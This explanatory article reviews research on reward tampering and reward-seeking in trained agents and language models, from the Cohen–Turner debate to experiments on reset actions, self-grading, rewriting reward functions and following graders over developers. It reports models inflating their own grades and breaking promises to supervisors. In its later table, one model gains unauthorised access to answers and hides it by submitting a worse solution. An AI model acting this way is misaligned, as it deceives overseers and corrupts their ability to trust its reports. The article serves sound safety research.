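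These two assumptions also make the argument hard to test. Cohen doubts that it applies to agents too weak to stop people from switching them off, because tampering would be a poor way for them to get reward in the long run. A present-day agent that leaves its reward alone is therefore not strong evidence against his argument. By the same reasoning, an agent that tampers clumsily is not behaving as he predicts.

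### Habits instead of goals

Turner objects that trained agents do not optimise reward, a point raised with Cohen on Hear This Idea. In the methods Turner mainly considers, a training algorithm uses each reward to adjust a neural network, making the computation that led to the reward more likely in similar situations. The network need not represent the reward, let alone value it.

Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's computations about rubbish and bins, since those were active when the reward arrived. Later the robot learns what the button does. Pressing the button itself would strengthen its tendency to press buttons, and it can predict that it would then collect less rubbish. If it has come to care about collecting rubbish, it has a reason to leave the button alone. The realistic agent described earlier keeps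 its utility function for the same reason, although the robot learned its goal in training rather than having it written down.

Training also cannot reinforce an action that never happens. If the robot has a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing the button at each step, it has about a 0.1% chance of pressing it at all in a million steps. In the other 99.9% of cases, the robot never receives the reward, so its size makes no difference. Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy usually assume that the agent tries everything often enough, but a real robot might not survive doing that.

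An accidental press early in training would be a problem because the reward would make another press more likely. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the consequences of pressing it. Screening each experience by the agent's current values, as MCVL does, could also stop the accident from becoming a habit.

A common reply is that training selects agents for high reward, so it should eventually produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for agents that want anything else that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as those that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproductive success, but few people make it their aim. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, because it is defined to maximise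 reward, but doubts that trained networks come to resemble AIXI.

### Cohen's reply

Cohen suggests avoiding the word "reward" and considering an agent playing a long series of unfamiliar video games. It can't know exactly what to do in each new game from habits it formed in earlier ones. To succeed, it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should try to do. If it can interfere with that observation, the argument about the camera applies. Similarly, an assistant might learn that "perfect, that's great" means it has done well, and then find a way to make its microphone pick up those words more often.

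Cohen also thinks that an agent is unlikely to get far more reward than any person could without in some sense trying to. He sees the claim that a chess program just wants to win and has no interest in reward as another way of saying that the program is convinced of the distal model. He prefers his own description because it shows how strong a bias towards that model the agent would need.

Cohen replies that evolution is slow and adapts organisms only to situations that have actually occurred. People evolved without sperm banks, so natural selection has had little time to adapt human behaviour to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate such a situation in advance and correct any policy that missed the opportunity. This is a good answer for algorithms that plan or train inside a learned model, but a weaker one for the simpler methods Turner mainly had in mind. Cohen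 expects, however, that a sufficiently capable network trained by any method would have to do something like hypothesis testing internally.

Turner does not rule out an agent that wants reward, and Cohen agrees that an agent with a strong enough bias towards the distal model would be safe from this particular failure. They disagree about which case is normal. The answer depends largely on whether useful agents will have to keep inferring their goals from signals they can influence, or will have acquired stable goals before they are capable enough to interfere with those signals.

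Turner originally reasoned that an agent could not have thoughts about reward early in training, so training could not reinforce them. But a language model is trained on a lot of text about rewards before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner now accepts that reinforcement learning could strengthen reward-seeking thoughts the model already has, but still does not expect ordinary training to produce a model whose main goal is its reward signal.

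### Needs that an agent can reset

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested agents trained with PPO, a widely used method of the kind Turner discusses. In the main task, an agent in a small grid had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It received a reward close to 1 for reaching the goal quickly, plus an extra reward based on three artificial needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew slowly until the agent did something to relieve it.

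The agent's "drive" was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Whenever the drive fell, the agent received the difference as a reward, and whenever it rose, the agent lost the difference. Over a whole episode the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

total extra reward = drive at the start − drive at the end ≤ 0.75

This limit holds however the agent behaves, so designers might expect such a reward to be safe, because the agent would gain so little from exploiting it.

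Metoyer then gave some agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. This is tampering, because it changes the information from which the program computes the reward. Using the reset at the start gives the full 0.75 immediately, but an agent that never reaches the goal can't get more than that in total. In both settings tested with the reset, the best of the solutions Metoyer checked earned a discounted total of at least 1.46 on each of 200 sample layouts. These solutions used the reset once or twice and then went to the goal, so an agent that maximised its reward would tamper a little and still do the task.

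The trained agents did not come to seek control of their reward. Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time near the end of training. PPO can rescale its learning signal during training, so Metoyer tried the first task both with and without rescaling. In the second task, KeyCorridor, the agent has to find a ball behind a locked door.

| Task | Growth of each need per step | Rescaled signal | Solved with the reset | Solved without the reset |
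|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Across the four DoorKey settings, agents with the reset solved 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

The agents' behaviour was close to random, so their reset presses do not show that they had become addicted to the reset. An agent choosing randomly among the seven actions would press it on 14.3% of steps. At the slower growth rate the agents typically pressed it on 6% or 10% of steps, and at the faster rate on 19% or 27%. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. Their total reward was around 0.7, less than half of what the best solutions earned. Metoyer reports that PPO failed to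 learn the task and that its policy stayed diffuse.

Part of the reason may be that the reset removes the rewards that normally guide the agent through the task. At the start, relieving the need to pick things up is worth 0.5² = 0.25. Sixteen steps after a reset at the slower growth rate, that need has grown back only to 0.1, so picking up the key is worth about 0.01. This cannot be the whole explanation, because with the rescaled signal, agents that received no extra reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, more often than agents with an extra reward they could reset.

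A modest penalty for each press of the reset solved the problem. Agents solved 3 of 20 runs with a penalty of 0.01 per press and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. In a simplified version of the grid, the best policy stops pressing the reset once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, which roughly matches where the training results changed. Designers can impose such a penalty only if they know which action does the tampering.

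Some agents without the reset gamed the task instead, repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. With the rescaled signal, none did so when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. Repeating the pickup did not benefit them either, because their other needs kept growing. On KeyCorridor, the behaviour appeared early in training and then mostly disappeared.

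Metoyer registered the predictions for each round before running it and reported that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed. This makes the main result more credible than is usual for small experiments by a single author. The comparison with the best solutions came afterwards.

The result partly supports Turner, since the agents did not come to pursue the highest reward available. It provides little evidence for or against Cohen's argument, which concerns agents that plan well. It also shows that access to a reward channel can ruin an agent's training even if the agent never develops the aim of controlling the channel, a danger that neither Turner nor Cohen emphasises.

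### Models that grade their own work

A language model can tamper with its reward even more simply if its developers use its own grades as the reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, David Africa and Hans Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions. In the first two, the reward was an external score, though in the second the model also graded its own answer. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

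The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average external score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Summaries showed the largest effect:

| | Grade ignored | Grade used as the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Grade inflation on summaries | about 0.55 | about 0.92 |

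The second condition matters because models may overrate their work without any incentive. On summaries, this overrating accounts for more than half of the inflation, and making the grade count added about 0.37. On the other two tasks, where it is clearer whether an answer is right, models whose grades did not count showed almost no inflation or graded themselves too harshly. Models whose grades counted still inflated them, by about 0.20 on film reviews.

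Llama's summaries also scored lower on the external measure when the model set its own reward, at about 0.05 compared with about 0.20 when the reward came from outside. Mistral, however, kept doing the task while inflating its grades, and still got about 75% of the arithmetic right.

This is tampering with the reward rather than gaming a task, since the model directly chooses the number it receives. But it is weak evidence that the models wanted reward. Training reinforced high grades each time the model gave one, so a habit of writing high numbers explains the result without any further motive. Turner's account would predict the same result. Because these models had 500 rounds of practice, the result doesn't test Cohen's more worrying claim that an agent would look for such an opportunity without having practised it.

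### Tampering without direct training

Denison and colleagues came closer to testing that claim in 2024. They trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, then gave the models access to their own reward function. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), some models rewrote the function in less than 1% of cases, although nobody had trained them to do so. Further training on ordinary behaviour and harmlessness did not eliminate this behaviour.

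The review treats this as a weak positive signal, because the sequence of tasks was artificial and might not arise in normal training. Both sides can reasonably cite the result. Learning to game tasks did sometimes lead to tampering with the reward, the step that worried Denison and colleagues, but a model that wanted reward above all else would presumably have tampered far more often. These models are also now quite old, so the tampering rate is weak evidence about current ones.

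### Following the grader

Newer work focuses less on whether models tamper with their reward function and more on whether they do what their developers want or what their grader rewards. (A grader is whatever scores the model's output, usually a program or another model.) The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, presents a way to tell them apart. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

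Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers gave each copy a coding task in which it promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but could not finish without it. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

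| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later version broke its promise at about the same high rate before reading any of the documents, so the documents did not make it more dishonest. Believing that the grader would reward honesty made it honest, even though its developers supposedly wanted it to complete the task.

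The researchers also used preferences that should not matter to a model, such as which of two equivalent ways to write a list in a program. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly chose the grader's preference over those of users and developers as training went on. When the documents gave users and developers conflicting preferences, with no grader involved, the effect changed comparatively little, so the models were not just becoming more responsive to documents in general. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, describes a similar increase in a second test of honesty, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports.

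Højmark and colleagues checked their method on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. On the list-writing preference, this model shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second model, which had learned the cheating less thoroughly, shifted much less. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents could still favour one authority over another.

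This resembles the first half of Cohen's thought experiment. The developers' wishes correspond to the number on the box, and the grader's judgement corresponds to the number at the camera. When the two differed, the later versions of o3 often followed the grader's judgement. That counts against a strong reading of Turner's claim, in which trained models have no particular interest in what gets rewarded. The experiment does not cover the second half of the thought experiment, since none of the models had to choose between doing a task and seizing control of its grader. The definition also does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval for some other purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

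Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes several such motives. For example, a model might aim above all to be selected for deployment, and give up reward if that helped. *Fitness-Seekers* also distinguishes these motives from fixed tricks, such as writing the expected answer to a faulty test directly into a program. A model can learn such a trick without considering its reward, so a high rate of cheating does not by itself show that a model is seeking reward.

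### What developers have observed

Some models reason about graders without being prompted to. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) calls this "metagaming", a term that OpenAI borrows from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move within it. Metagaming differs from reward-seeking because a model can think about its grader and then ignore what the grader rewards.

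Højmark and colleagues collect several reports of related behaviour:

| Model | Observation | Type of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of o3 before safety training | Reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts on tests designed to reveal this, and acted to satisfy it in 39–42% | Reward-seeking |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where it wrote nothing about grading | Awareness only |
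| Claude Fable 5 | Increasingly distinguished, internally, between environments that were easier and harder to exploit | Awareness that affected behaviour |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that the evaluator METR had tested with the same set-up | Gaming |
| Claude Mythos | Gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution to avoid suspicion | Gaming, with concealment |

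The Fable 5 result is the most informative about causes. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. The representation was therefore influencing the model's behaviour, and was not just background knowledge about how AI training works.

The Mythos case is harder to classify. Looking up the answers counts as gaming because it doesn't change the scoring process. Making the result look less suspicious goes further, because it misleads anyone who checks the scores. But the model lowered its score to avoid detection, which a desire only for the highest possible reward would not explain. None of these reports describes a model that took lasting control of its reward, as Cohen's argument would predict for a sufficiently advanced agent.

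Gaming may still cause other problems. Højmark and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), among others, showing that models trained on overt reward hacking also misbehave more often in situations unlike their training. The proposed explanation is that the models learn to treat the grader's approval as a separate target from doing the task properly. Developers can partly prevent this by wording the training instructions so that they no longer conflict with the rewarded behaviour, though the models may still generalise in undesirable ways.

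Developers can instead penalise the cheating, but this works only on cheating they can detect. In experiments described in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), penalties prevented the hacks that a monitor caught, but the models still learned the ones it missed.

Reward-seeking may be harder still to train away, because training has nothing to penalise when a model correctly guesses what the grader rewards. If developers punish dishonesty, such a model may learn only that this grader rewards honesty. The later version of o3 broke its promise 9% of the time when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so it could have looked fairly trustworthy in a test where it held that belief.
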